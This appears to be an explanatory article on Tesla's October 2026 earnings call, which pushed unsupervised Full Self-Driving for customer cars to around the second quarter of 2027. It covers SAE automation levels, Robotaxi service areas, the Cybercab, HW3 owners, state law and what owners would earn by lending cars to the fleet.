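# Tesla's October 2026 delay of unsupervised Full Self-Driving for customer cars to 2027

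## Tesla's driving software, robotaxi service and Cybercab

On its earnings call on 21 October 2026, Tesla said that customers' cars would begin to drive without human supervision around the second quarter of 2027. Its previous target was the fourth quarter of 2026. Tesla also said it was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of 2026.

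Tesla already runs some of its own cars as unsupervised taxis in a handful of American cities. It has delayed bringing unsupervised driving to cars that people have bought.

### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the car industry, publishes a scale of driving automation from level 0, where the human does everything, to level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. Only levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much for Tesla's announcement.

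| SAE level | Who must watch the road? | Who must act when the system fails? | Tesla example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, all the time | The human, at once and often without warning | FSD (Supervised) in a customer car |
| 3 | The system | The human, when the car asks | None |
| 4 | The system | The system, which must bring the car to a safe stop | A Robotaxi with no staff aboard |

At level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must stay awake, sober and able to drive, because the car can hand back the driving. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, therefore counts only levels 4 and 5 as "unsupervised". That seems right, since a taxi carrying only a passenger in the back has no one to take over. A level 4 system drives only within limits on place and conditions set by its maker, such as a mapped part of a city, while a level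 5 system has no such limits. Tesla's driverless taxis keep to mapped service areas, which puts them at level 4.

A maker assigns an SAE level according to the job it has designed the system to do, not strictly how well the system drives. Software that never made a mistake would still be level 2 if Tesla required owners to watch the road. Driving becomes "unsupervised" when Tesla tells the owner to stop watching and takes responsibility for handling any problems, such as a burst tyre or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Law and contract, rather than the SAE scale, determine who pays after a crash, but a company will find it hard to blame owners for inattention if it has told them they need not pay attention.

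The shift in responsibility also means that the software must be much more reliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of every 100. Car and driver together then let one mistake through per million miles. Without the driver, the software would have to be a hundred times more reliable to match that rate. An owner's report of a month without touching the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the software can drive unsupervised. If that month came to 1,000 miles, software with this error rate would get through it without a dangerous mistake about nine times in ten.

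### FSD (Supervised): the software in customer cars

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to owners. It steers, brakes, follows a route, handles traffic lights and merging lanes, and can park in a driveway or at the kerb at the end of a trip. A human must watch throughout and stay ready to take over, which makes it a level 2 system, although the words "Full Self-Driving" suggest more automation. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name only in 2024. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a quarterly report to shareholders, has a footnote to the product's name that reads: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous."

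FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report on the results for the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent. Those figures are consistent with the 1.04 million subscriptions Tesla reported for the third quarter of 2025. Tesla reported 1.48 million at the end of June 2026, so the total grew by about 260,000 in the third quarter, compared with 200,000 in the second.

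Tesla uses "subscription" loosely, counting people who paid once upfront as well as those who pay monthly, but not free trials. Tesla has delivered a little over 10 million cars, so there is roughly one active subscription for every six of them, and a somewhat higher share of those still on the road. The share is far higher among new buyers. More than 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter reportedly came with a subscription, up from a little over 55% in the second quarter.

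The 2027 date applies to these owners, but not all of them have a car that could run unsupervised Full Self-Driving. Tesla's cars carry different generations of in-car computer, including Hardware 3 (HW3, also called AI3) and its successor, AI4 (also called Hardware 4). According to Electrek (2026), chief executive Elon Musk said in April 2026 that HW3 cannot support unsupervised driving because it has only an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory.

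FSD (Supervised) is also sold outside the United States. By the end of the third quarter it was available in nine European Union countries, where it reportedly had more than 100,000 users. Approval in those countries covers a level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road, and does not carry over to a level 4 system.

### Robotaxi: Tesla's own cars, carrying paying passengers

Robotaxi, Tesla's paid ride service, opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with mid-sized Model Y SUVs. Musk had announced the plan that January, and Fortune (2025) reported it as a promise to launch "unsupervised FSD" in the city by June. The service opened on schedule, but each car had a Tesla employee, known as a safety monitor, in the passenger seat.

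Whether a car with a monitor aboard counts as unsupervised is debatable. The software did all of the driving, and the monitor had no steering wheel. But the monitor was there to watch the road and stop the car if necessary, which is supervision by the first of the two questions above. The arrangement lasted for months. Late in 2025, Musk was still saying that the monitors would be gone from Austin in about three weeks, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026) reports that Tesla removed them from some of its Austin cars in 2026. The service had no rides that were clearly level 4 until then.

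The name "Robotaxi" still covers more than one kind of operation. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla listed seven metropolitan areas where the service was live. It described six as "ramping unsupervised": Austin, Dallas and Houston in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida, where rides had begun only in July. The seventh was the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver sits behind the wheel and the car runs on FSD (Supervised), the same level 2 product that customers use, under a Californian permit for carrying passengers. A Robotaxi ride in Austin can therefore be two SAE levels above one in San Francisco. The term "ramping" also does not make clear what share of a city's cars run with no staff aboard.

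Unsupervised driving is easier to offer in these cars partly because Tesla owns them. The company decides which streets they may use and when to keep them off the road, such as in bad weather. It can clean the cameras every night and call the whole fleet back within hours if a fault turns up. A customer car goes wherever its owner wants, sometimes with dirty cameras, and the owner may put off repairs. Any date for unsupervised driving in customer cars has to allow for these differences as well as for the quality of the driving.

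### Cybercab: a car that no passenger can drive

Tesla designed the Cybercab for this service, with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Jewiss, drawing on Tesla's rider guide, reports that it is 55.4 inches (1.41 metres) high and 69 inches (1.75 metres) wide, with a 572-litre boot that holds about two checked bags and two carry-ons. Eight exterior cameras capture the road around it. It has no lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance directly and that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, fits to its cars. Tesla's other cars also lack lidar, which is partly why the company can use the same software across them. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October that the Cybercab and the Model Y taxis run the same software and that customers will get it with a version called FSD v15 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings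 call*).

The Cybercab's lack of driving controls matters more than the rest of its design. If a Model Y's software is not good enough for level 4, the car can still operate at level 2 with a human supervising from the driver's seat. Nobody inside a Cybercab can take over, which rules out levels 2 and 3, so a Cybercab that is not allowed to drive itself at level 4 cannot carry its owner anywhere. Tesla can manage this risk in its own fleet by holding cars back until it trusts the software in a given city. The design is a stranger choice for a car sold to private buyers, which is why the two dates from October seem odd together.

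Jewiss reports that the first Cybercab left the production line at Tesla's Texas factory in February 2026. Tesla says production started in the second quarter, which is consistent with Jewiss's date if the February car was an early build. Engineers began testing production cars on public roads that quarter, and employees began taking rides around the factory grounds in July. Paid rides for the public started in Austin on 3 September 2026.

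Tesla lists an installed capacity of more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year but warns that capacity is not the same as the current rate of production. Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* reports that the company had built only a few hundred by late October, and that the federal government is investigating the car because it lacks some required equipment. No Cybercabs had gone to buyers. Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* says every Cybercab being built was joining Tesla's own fleet.

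Nearly everything Tesla said about these products in October came from three people. Elluswamy, who runs the work on the driving software, gave the second-quarter date for customer cars. Lars Moravy, the vice president of engineering, is responsible for the vehicles and gave the year-end target for the Cybercab. Musk spoke after Moravy and said Tesla would keep the vast majority of Cybercabs for itself.

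## What Tesla said on 21 October 2026

Tesla gave the 2027 date while answering questions from ordinary shareholders on the call. Before each set of quarterly results, shareholders post questions on a platform called Say and vote on them, with votes weighted by the number of shares they hold. Travis Axelrod, Tesla's head of investor relations, reads some of the questions aloud on the call, and an executive answers. On 21 October he read nine, including "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?", which holders of about 1.1 million shares had backed.

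Electrek, the site Lambert writes for, had published the ranking of questions a day earlier, so Tesla's executives had good reason to expect this one. They could also skip questions, as they did with one about free upgrades for HW3 cars. Any vagueness in the answer was therefore probably deliberate, or at least avoidable.

### The order of the answers

财联社's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call, includes no date for customer cars in the opening remarks by Musk and Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer. Musk said that FSD was the main reason demand for Tesla's cars exceeded production. He described unsupervised mileage as growing exponentially, and said that the Cybercab fleet in Austin had grown tenfold since its launch, which he said was a month earlier but was actually seven weeks earlier. All of that growth was in Tesla's own fleet.

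Axelrod first asked how the Cybercab would expand beyond Austin while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was reviewing it. Elluswamy replied that Austin had come first only because the first cars were there.

Elluswamy also answered the second question, which was about customer cars. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, published on the afternoon of the call, Lambert (2026) reports that Elluswamy tied unsupervised FSD in these cars to the release of FSD v15 and gave the date as "somewhere around Q2 next year". As a first step, Lambert writes, owners would add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, and Tesla would run the operation.

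郭 (2026), in *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*, a Chinese summary of the call, reports that Tesla would open unsupervised driving to some customers first and expand access gradually. 郭 also lists conditions in a garbled passage. Customer cars would apparently have to connect to systems in Europe and elsewhere, and meet Tesla's requirements for managing redundancy, which usually means backup parts that take over when others fail. The redundancy requirement makes sense for a car with nobody watching the road. The connection requirement is hard to reconcile with a service that runs only in American cities, and may be a mistranslation.

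Axelrod's third question was about owning a Cybercab. Moravy said that Tesla was "trying" to get the car to customers by the end of 2026. He said the company would "start small" with customers while it learned about delivery, ownership and fleet management. Dow and Hogan transcribe the answer slightly differently. In Dow's version Tesla is producing "a lot" of Cybercabs in Texas, and in Hogan's it is producing them "on the line". Hogan's wording fits better with a total of a few hundred cars. Both versions include the word "trying", so Moravy gave the end of 2026 as a goal without committing to it.

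Musk added that the Cybercab would mainly be "transport as a service", and that the cars people would want to own were the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster sports car.

Moravy was probably answering a separate question, although Dow presents the remarks as part of the answer about customer cars. If Dow's version were right, Tesla would have given one date for the software and, in the same answer, an earlier date for a car that cannot move without it. Lambert's list of the questions Axelrod read includes Cybercab ownership as a separate item, 郭 also separates the two, and Hogan says Moravy was replying to a question about customer deliveries. Hogan and Dow published within about 15 minutes of each other that afternoon, so small slips are likely, whereas Lambert compiled the list a day later.

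The separation does little to help Tesla, though. In Dow's transcript, Moravy refers to "all the things Ashok mentioned" about autonomous vehicles in customers' hands. He had evidently heard his colleague discuss the subject and still gave the earlier date for the Cybercab.

### "Around Q2" and "the middle of next year"

Reports differ on the date Tesla gave. Lambert quotes Elluswamy as saying "somewhere around Q2 next year". Dow quotes "middle of next year", attributes it only to Tesla, and explains it as the second quarter of 2027. 郭 gives "around the middle of next year" in Chinese. Elluswamy may have used both expressions, or Dow and 郭 may have paraphrased. Lambert's version is the better one to rely on because it names the speaker and includes the hedge "somewhere around", which someone tidying up a quotation would be unlikely to add.

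The two versions are close, because Tesla's second quarter runs from April to June and so ends at the middle of the year. A launch in July or August 2027 would miss the second quarter but would still count as the middle of the year, and arguably as "somewhere around Q2". A launch in October 2027 would fit neither version, so a reader could reasonably wait until the end of September 2027 before calling the October 2026 statement wrong.

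It is less clear what Tesla would have to do by then. If 郭's account is right and only some customers get unsupervised driving first, Tesla could meet the date by enabling it on a few dozen owners' cars in one Texas city, with no change for owners elsewhere. Tesla met its June 2025 date for Austin with a similarly limited launch, in which every taxi carried an employee.

The release of FSD v15 is also separate from the start of unsupervised driving, since Tesla could send owners the new version and still require them to watch the road. In a transcript on Equibles, apparently of the April 2026 call, Tesla says that v15 would arrive "hopefully by the end of this year, but certainly by early next year". 财联社, in its summary of the October call, says that ordinary owners would get it soon. If v15 arrives on schedule and the second-quarter target for unsupervised driving holds, owners would have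 v15 for some weeks or months before any of them could stop supervising. Its release would be a necessary step, but it would not mean that Tesla had delivered what the shareholders asked about. A late v15 would be an early sign that the second-quarter target was slipping.

### Forecasts, targets and commitments

Tesla's statements about the future can be forecasts, targets or commitments, but news reports tend to turn all three into things that Tesla "will" do. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen. A target is what the company is working towards, with no indication of how likely it is to get there. A commitment is a promise of a result, so the company breaks its word if the result does not come.

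| Speaker | Statement | Kind | Hedge or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elluswamy | Unsupervised driving will reach customer cars around the second quarter of 2027 | Forecast | "Somewhere around"; only some customers at first |
| Elluswamy | Customers will get the taxis' software with FSD v15 | Close to a commitment | No separate date for v15 in the reported answer |
| Moravy | The first Cybercabs will reach customers by the end of 2026 | Target | "Trying"; small numbers |
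| Moravy | Tesla will come to sell mainly autonomous vehicles, starting with the Cybercab | Forecast | No date beyond "as Tesla grows" |
| Musk | Tesla will own the vast majority of Cybercabs | Forecast, about something Tesla controls | "Primarily", "essentially"; no number |
| Musk | Robotaxi will matter to Tesla's revenue and profit in 2027 | Conditional forecast | Only if unsupervised mileage keeps growing by about 15% a week |

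Elluswamy's date counts as a forecast partly because shareholders had asked when they could "anticipate" the feature. 郭 also uses the Chinese word for "expects" in reporting the reply. Some reporters called the date a target instead, but the difference is small in practice because Tesla is obviously working towards its own forecast, and neither word makes the date a commitment.

Moravy's statement is weaker than Elluswamy's, although its date is nearer and more exact, because it commits Tesla only to trying. It could still be true if no customer has a Cybercab on 1 January 2027. The target would also be easy to meet. One delivery in December would be enough, because Moravy gave no minimum number, and "customers" could include a business that buys cars for a fleet.

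The last row of the table comes from 郭, who reports that Musk expected Robotaxi to become a more important business around the third quarter of 2027, provided that mileage kept growing by 15% a week. That is a demanding condition. At that rate mileage doubles every five weeks, and by the end of June 2027 it would be about 150 times its level on the day of the call. Such growth is common when a fleet is tiny but hard to sustain as it gets larger. The condition does make the forecast easy to check for anyone with Tesla's mileage figures. In the reported answer, Elluswamy gave no comparable measure for his date, only the release of v15.

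The three men left out most of what an owner would need to know to plan. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, notes that Tesla has yet to explain what owners would earn or how insurance would work. According to Lambert, Tesla also did not mention the older HW3 computer on the call, so owners of cars with that computer were not told whether the date applied to them.

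A date in Tesla's written results would carry more weight than a spoken one, because companies check such documents line by line. 苏's passage on FSD and Robotaxi, drawn from those results, covers subscriptions, European approvals and mileage but gives no date for customer cars. This is only weak evidence that Tesla kept the date out of writing, because a journalist summarising a long document could easily have dropped it.

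### A delay, a restriction or a new offer

Reporters who covered the call described it quite differently. On Electrek, Lambert presented the answer as a delay until the second quarter of 2027, after which owners' cars would drive unsupervised only inside Robotaxi's service areas. The French technology site Clubic presented it the same way the next morning. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*, told readers they would have to be patient, and contrasted the wait with Tesla's plan to deliver Cybercabs before the end of the year despite a federal investigation.

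Mehrotra, writing for Digital Trends, reported the same arrangement as something Tesla will "let" owners do. An owner who has always wanted the car to earn money as a taxi might well read it that way. Lambert had in mind an owner who paid for FSD expecting to sleep in the back on the way to any destination, and for that person a place in Tesla's managed fleet is much less than the original promise. Mehrotra also limited the offer to the Model Y, while the shareholders' question covered customer cars in general and Lambert wrote of owners' vehicles without naming a model. The narrower version may just reflect the model that Tesla already uses for its taxis.

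Other outlets gave the date little or no prominence. *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production* (Sinkewicz, 2026), a Fox Business report, led with strong demand and the coming launch of the Cybercab in Dallas. 郭 listed unsupervised driving among Musk's big announcements, under a heading about its arrival in cars next year. That article did not mention that Tesla had been aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, so someone who read only that article would have mistaken the delay for progress.

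"Delay" is the best supported of these descriptions, because it depends only on two dates, both from Tesla. The restriction to service areas is an inference. In the body of the article, Lambert introduces it with "So", as a conclusion from Elluswamy's remark about joining the managed fleet, but it appears as fact in the headline and in Loupia's summary. The inference is natural, because a car in Tesla's fleet would presumably go where the fleet goes. But Elluswamy may have been describing only the first stage, and his reported words do not rule out private trips elsewhere later. Tesla has named no terms for a new offer, so there is not yet much for an owner to accept.

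News reports also made the Cybercab statement sound more certain. Dow and Hogan both quote Moravy's "trying", but Dow opens by reporting that Tesla said it "will sell" the car to consumers by the end of the year, and Hogan opens by reporting that Tesla "will deliver" it. 郭 attributes the date to Musk and says in the introduction that sales of a level 4 car will begin at the end of the year. 财联社 is closer to Moravy's wording, reporting deliveries to customers in small batches at the end of 2026, but its summary also omits "trying".

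Hogan also says that Musk "quickly walked back" ambitions for how many Cybercabs Tesla would deliver to private buyers. That is a fair reading, because Moravy had left room for large numbers by saying that Tesla would start small and then scale up, whereas Musk made clear that private ownership would remain a sideline for the Cybercab. Musk did not change the year-end date. Hogan describes Musk's position as a departure from his earlier pitch, in which private owners would send their cars out to earn money. On the same call, Elluswamy described a way for owners of ordinary Teslas to join the taxi business, and Musk said that Tesla would keep most of the Cybercabs.

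## What "unsupervised in customer cars" would cover

The shareholders asked about "FSD unsupervised in customer cars", which could describe three products that would be worth very different amounts to an owner.

With go-anywhere driving, the car would take its owner anywhere she could drive it, while she read or slept. With service-area driving, it would do this only inside a mapped part of a city, and she would have to drive or supervise everywhere else. With fleet use, the car would drive itself only when she lent it to Robotaxi to carry paying passengers while she was at work or on holiday, so none of her own trips would be unsupervised.

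Each of these would put a privately owned car on the road with nobody responsible for supervising it, so Tesla could launch any one of them and say it had kept its promise. Fleet use is the easiest because the car would join an existing operation, on streets and at hours that Tesla picks. Go-anywhere driving is much harder because the car would have to drive without help in towns where Tesla has never run a driverless taxi and has no staff nearby to retrieve it.

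### What Tesla has described

Lambert reported that Elluswamy said in October that unsupervised driving in customer cars would mean fleet use, at least as a first step. Mehrotra understood the plan the same way, but wrote the next morning and may have relied on Lambert's article.

The evidence that Tesla meant only fleet use is weaker, since the limit to Robotaxi's service areas is Lambert's inference. 郭's summary of the answer does not mention the taxi fleet, and a release to some customers and then to more would fit any of the three products. But 郭's conditions on connection and redundancy sound more like rules for a car that Tesla will manage, so Lambert is probably right about the first step.

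In April, Tesla described a much broader product. According to the transcript on Equibles, the company expected unsupervised FSD to be "available anywhere in the world that it is legal to do so", limited by law rather than by a map. On the same call, Musk guessed that it would be ready "probably in the fourth quarter", according to The Driven's *Musk delays release of Roadster, Optimus and unsupervised FSD*. If Musk's guess was about this broader product and the date Elluswamy gave in October was for fleet use, Tesla has narrowed the product as well as delayed it, and the version it described in April is delayed by more than two quarters.

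At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk was 99% confident, according to 财联社, that unsupervised FSD would be able to run all over the world in 2027, though governments might hold it up. He also described a scheme for owners' cars, a cross between Uber and Airbnb, but gave no start date for it. Lambert's reading of the October delay suggests the opposite, with a date for the fleet but none for driving everywhere. Tesla may have changed its plan in those six weeks, or Musk may have been talking about what the software will be able to do and Elluswamy about what Tesla will release, in which case both could be right.

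The two men also differed on how much control an owner would have. In Elluswamy's account, Tesla would run the operation. In December Musk said that owners would decide when their cars joined and left, and which passengers they served. This is closer to his description in January 2025, when he hoped people would add their cars to the fleet while on holiday, like an "Airbnb inventory" (Fortune, 2025). *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own* (Mathews, 2025) reports that six months later he was still giving 2026 as the year for this. An owner could choose the hours while Tesla handled the rides, much as Uber drivers choose when to work. Letting owners choose passengers would be harder in a service that sends the nearest car.

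Tesla has not offered service-area driving to owners of its ordinary cars, although it looks like a natural intermediate step. Tesla may offer it on the Cybercab first. A private buyer's Cybercab would have to drive its owner unsupervised from the day of delivery, presumably in places that Tesla has approved. Musk said in December that the software for personal use was a week or two from release. If Tesla delivers even one Cybercab with that software to a private buyer this month, a customer's car will be driving unsupervised well before the second quarter of 2027, although Model Y owners will not yet have the feature.

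### Where Robotaxi runs now

Fleet use and service-area driving would both depend on the size of Robotaxi's service areas, and most of these are small.

| Metropolitan area | Driverless rides since | Cars | What the area covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Early 2026 | Model Y, Cybercab | Includes downtown |
| Dallas | April 2026 | Model Y, Cybercab | A small zone at launch |
| Houston | April 2026 | Model Y, 34 in late October | About 25 square miles at launch, larger since October |
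| Miami | July 2026 | Model Y, with Cybercabs due in December | Mostly West Miami, with a strip towards Doral and Sweetwater |
| Orlando | July 2026 | Model Y | A small zone at launch |
| Tampa | July 2026 | Model Y | A small zone at launch |
| San Francisco Bay Area | None | Model Y with a human driver | Not a driverless service |

The April date for Dallas and Houston comes from Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). According to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida by the December meeting, two more than the six driverless areas in the table. Part of that increase could come from counting cities separately where Tesla had previously counted a whole metropolitan area. Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places for the Cybercab.

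Houston shows that a service area can grow quickly on a map even though few cars may serve it. The original zone, around Jersey Village and Willowbrook in the north-west of Harris County, was miles from the city centre and about 4% of the size of the city of Houston. On 26 October Tesla extended it south-east to downtown and Bellaire. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, notes that Robotaxi Tracker, an independent count of Tesla's taxis, listed only 34 driverless Model Ys for the whole enlarged zone. Even in the original zone alone, that would have been fewer than 1.5 cars per square mile.

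Lambert reports that inside these areas the taxis also take low-speed routes, mostly stay off highways and skip the harder parts of town. In September they ran from 6 am to 10 pm every day, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Until August they had run until 2 am, and Tesla gave no reason for the cut. On 4 September Elluswamy told a user on X that the next piece of v15 would make 24-hour service possible in about a month. According to 郭, Tesla still described 24-hour service as a hope on the earnings call nearly seven weeks later, and listed night driving and highways among the conditions it had yet to validate.

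Counts of the whole fleet vary widely because a registered car may not be carrying passengers. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Texas motor vehicle register listed 420 Tesla robotaxis in early September, including 45 Cybercabs. It also cites a count of about 200 cars cleared to run unsupervised and an estimate from amateur trackers that only about 85 were active nationwide. Tesla said in December that it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), though some of those may be parked at the factory or still in testing.

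Customers' cars could soon outnumber all of these. If one FSD subscriber in a hundred lent a car to Robotaxi, Tesla would gain about 17,000 taxis. Its present operation could not clean, charge and dispatch that many, and most subscribers live far from a service area, so Tesla would probably start with a small group of owners in one or two cities.

### A commute into Houston

Suppose a Model Y owner commutes from Katy, a suburb about 30 miles west of downtown Houston, to an office downtown, and the last six miles of her drive are inside the service area.

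With go-anywhere driving, an owner could sleep from her driveway to the office door. The car could then go home to charge, or fetch her children from school, and come back for her at five.

With service-area driving, she would drive the first 24 miles herself, or use FSD (Supervised) and watch the road, as she can today. Once inside the area, she could read a book. But if the software kept to the same roads as the taxis, she would have to leave the motorway to do so, and six miles of city streets might take 20 minutes, compared with 10 on the motorway. The journey home would be more awkward, because the car would have to hand the driving back to her at the edge of the area. If she had fallen asleep, it would have to find somewhere safe to stop.

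Fleet use would not change her own commute. She would watch the road all the way to the office, then get out and release the car to Robotaxi, which would send it around central Houston until she needed it again. The car could not start work from her driveway, because Katy is outside the area where Tesla's taxis drive unsupervised, so it would earn nothing on days she worked from home. A neighbour who commuted to an office in Katy could not take part without first driving into the city and finding another way home.

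An owner who lived and worked inside the area would notice much less difference between the three, at least on weekdays. But few of the people who paid for FSD live and work there, so it matters a lot which product Elluswamy meant.

### Which cars qualify

A car needs the AI4 computer. In April Tesla said v15 would run on AI4, and it began sending v15 to customers in North America on 21 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). So many owners already have the software version that Elluswamy tied to unsupervised driving, though they must still watch the road while using it.

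Tesla has been less clear about which models would be covered. Mehrotra mentioned only the Model Y. In December Musk also included the Model 3 and the Cybercab, and possibly the Model S and Model X, according to 财联社. 财闻 reports that every model could eventually join the taxi fleet. Tesla has not given a sequence or a date for any of them, so owners of an AI4 Model S know only that Tesla has not ruled out their car.

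AI4 owners also have some reason to worry about the next computer, AI5. Tesla expects to start mass-producing it in the second quarter of 2027, the same quarter it is targeting for unsupervised driving in customer cars. Musk said in December that Tesla had not yet reached the limits of AI4, and that its software ran about ten times more efficiently on that computer than in early 2025. Tesla gave similar assurances about HW3 for years before it withdrew them. When a Cybertruck owner asked about upgrades, Musk discussed ways to move from AI4 to later computers but gave no plan, price or timetable.

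### What happened to HW3 owners

Tesla began building cars with HW3 in 2019 and started switching production to AI4 in 2023. It built more than three million cars with HW3 and told buyers that the cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Some buyers paid up to $10,000 for the software, according to The Driven, and the US price peaked at $15,000 in 2022.

Musk's explanation in April 2026, that HW3 has too little memory bandwidth for unsupervised driving, is plausible. Tesla's driving software is a large neural network, and the computer must fetch its parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory each time it decides what to do next. To use invented rates, if memory bandwidth were the only limit, a network that ran 24 times a second on AI4 would run only three times a second with an eighth of the bandwidth. At 60 mph, the car would then travel about nine metres between decisions,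 compared with a little over one metre on AI4. A bigger network makes the problem worse because the computer has more parameters to fetch, and v15's network has about ten times as many as v14's, according to 华尔街见闻. Tesla can shrink a network to fit the older computer, but the car would probably drive less well.

Musk said these owners could trade in their car for a newer one or have Tesla refit it. Refitting so many cars would take a network of new workshops, which Musk called "micro-factories". The Driven treated this as good news for owners, and it does go further than an apology. But owners cannot plan around the offer without knowing where and when the workshops will open, or how much Tesla will credit them for a trade-in.

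In October shareholders asked, in part, "When will owners know whether they can upgrade their hardware for free". Lambert reports that the question ranked fifth on the list, with 557 votes from holders of 652,900 shares. Axelrod passed over it and read out lower-ranked questions about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and about mapping. No analyst raised the subject either. Tesla may not have had an answer ready, since a free refit for every HW3 owner who bought FSD would be very expensive. Even so, the owners' question had changed since April from when the refit would come to whether they would have to pay for it.

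Some owners had already sued. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed two groups of California owners to sue Tesla together over its claims that their cars had the hardware to drive themselves. Tesla's sales contracts send most disputes to private arbitration, so the case covers only Californians who had opted out of that clause or who bought before it applied. Other owners would generally have to bring their claims individually.

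Musk's April statement should help any HW3 owner who sues, because in it he conceded the main technical point. Musk also said of HW3, "We did think at one point it would have that", so Tesla might argue that it made an honest mistake about a hard engineering problem. That defense would work better against a fraud claim than against a refund claim, since the owners paid for something their cars cannot do, whatever Tesla believed at the time.

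### Who may run a car with no driver

In the United States, the federal government regulates how carmakers build vehicles, and the states regulate who may drive them. A Model Y has a steering wheel and pedals, so most of the obstacles to running one without a driver are in state law. The three states where Robotaxi operates have very different rules.

Florida has the loosest rules. Since 2019 its law has treated the automated driving system as the car's operator whenever the system is engaged, and has not required a licensed human in the vehicle. The state issues no special permit. A private owner could therefore ride unsupervised, or send out an empty car, as soon as Tesla released software that met the legal definition of a fully autonomous vehicle. Carrying paying passengers on a driverless network requires at least $1 million of liability insurance.

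Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017, provided they are insured, record data, meet federal safety standards and can obey traffic law. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires businesses to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods with no human driver. A car owner would therefore not need authorisation to ride to work in her own car, but she would need it to carry paying passengers in the same car.

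She could hardly get that authorisation herself. An applicant has to vouch for how the system behaves when it fails and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the car, and only Tesla has the information to do either. The practical route would be for Tesla to add her car to its own authorisation, which would also let Tesla remove the car at any time.

California is much stricter. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues manufacturers separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Companies that carry paying passengers also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A car's owner cannot apply for a deployment permit, and changing a setting in the car does not remove the need for one. A manufacturer can get one for cars that it sells, as Mercedes-Benz did in 2023 for a level 3 system that drives in slow motorway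 traffic.

Lambert says Tesla still uses safety drivers in the Bay Area because it does not want to give California the data the state requires from systems above level 2. That may well be part of the reason, since Tesla guards its crash data closely. But Tesla might also be holding off because it doubts its software can handle San Francisco, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart. Either way, Tesla's promise to offer unsupervised FSD anywhere it is legal excludes California, long its largest US market, until the company applies for a permit and gets one.

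### What an owner would need to know before lending a car

Tesla has not published terms for owners' cars in the fleet. Its share of the fare matters most, because owners' margins look thin. Suppose the car from Katy carries passengers for 40 miles during a working day at $1 a mile, and drives another 20 miles empty between rides. If Tesla kept 30% of the fares, the owner would receive $28. Electricity, tyres and lost resale value might cost her 30 cents for each of the 60 miles, or $18, leaving $10 a day. If Tesla kept half, she would be left with $2. In 2019 Musk suggested that Tesla would take 25% to 30%, but that was six years before the company ran a ride service.

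She would also be competing with Tesla. Her costs in this example are 45 cents for each mile with a passenger. 郭 reports that Tesla hopes to cut its own costs to 37 cents a mile as it expands. If fares fell towards that level, she would lose money on every trip. Demand is also likely to peak when people travel to and from work, which is when she needs the car herself.

At $10 a day, the owner from Katy would need five days to earn enough for one $50 clean. When an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab raised the subject of cleaning in December, Musk warned that "the taxi life is a hard life" and said that passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Tesla cleans its own taxis at its depots, but it has not said whether it would clean customers' cars too, or charge the passenger who made the mess.

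The owner's ordinary car insurance would probably not apply, since American personal policies usually exclude carrying passengers for a fee. The owner would have to buy commercial insurance, which could cost more than the car earned, or Tesla would have to insure the car while it was in service. A single policy for the whole fleet seems more workable, because an insurer cannot price the risk of a driverless Tesla from the owner's driving record.

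Liability after a crash is the hardest term to settle. If the software ran a red light, the owner would have a strong case that Tesla was at fault, because she was not in the car and had no control over it. Her case would be weaker if the car slid on tyres she should have replaced, or failed to detect a cyclist because she had left a camera dirty. Under traffic law, Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, which presumably means Tesla when a car runs its software on a subscription. That rule determines who gets the ticket, but who pays an injured passenger would depend on negligence and product liability law, and on whatever the owner signed when she added her car to the fleet.

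## Whether the software is ready to drive without supervision

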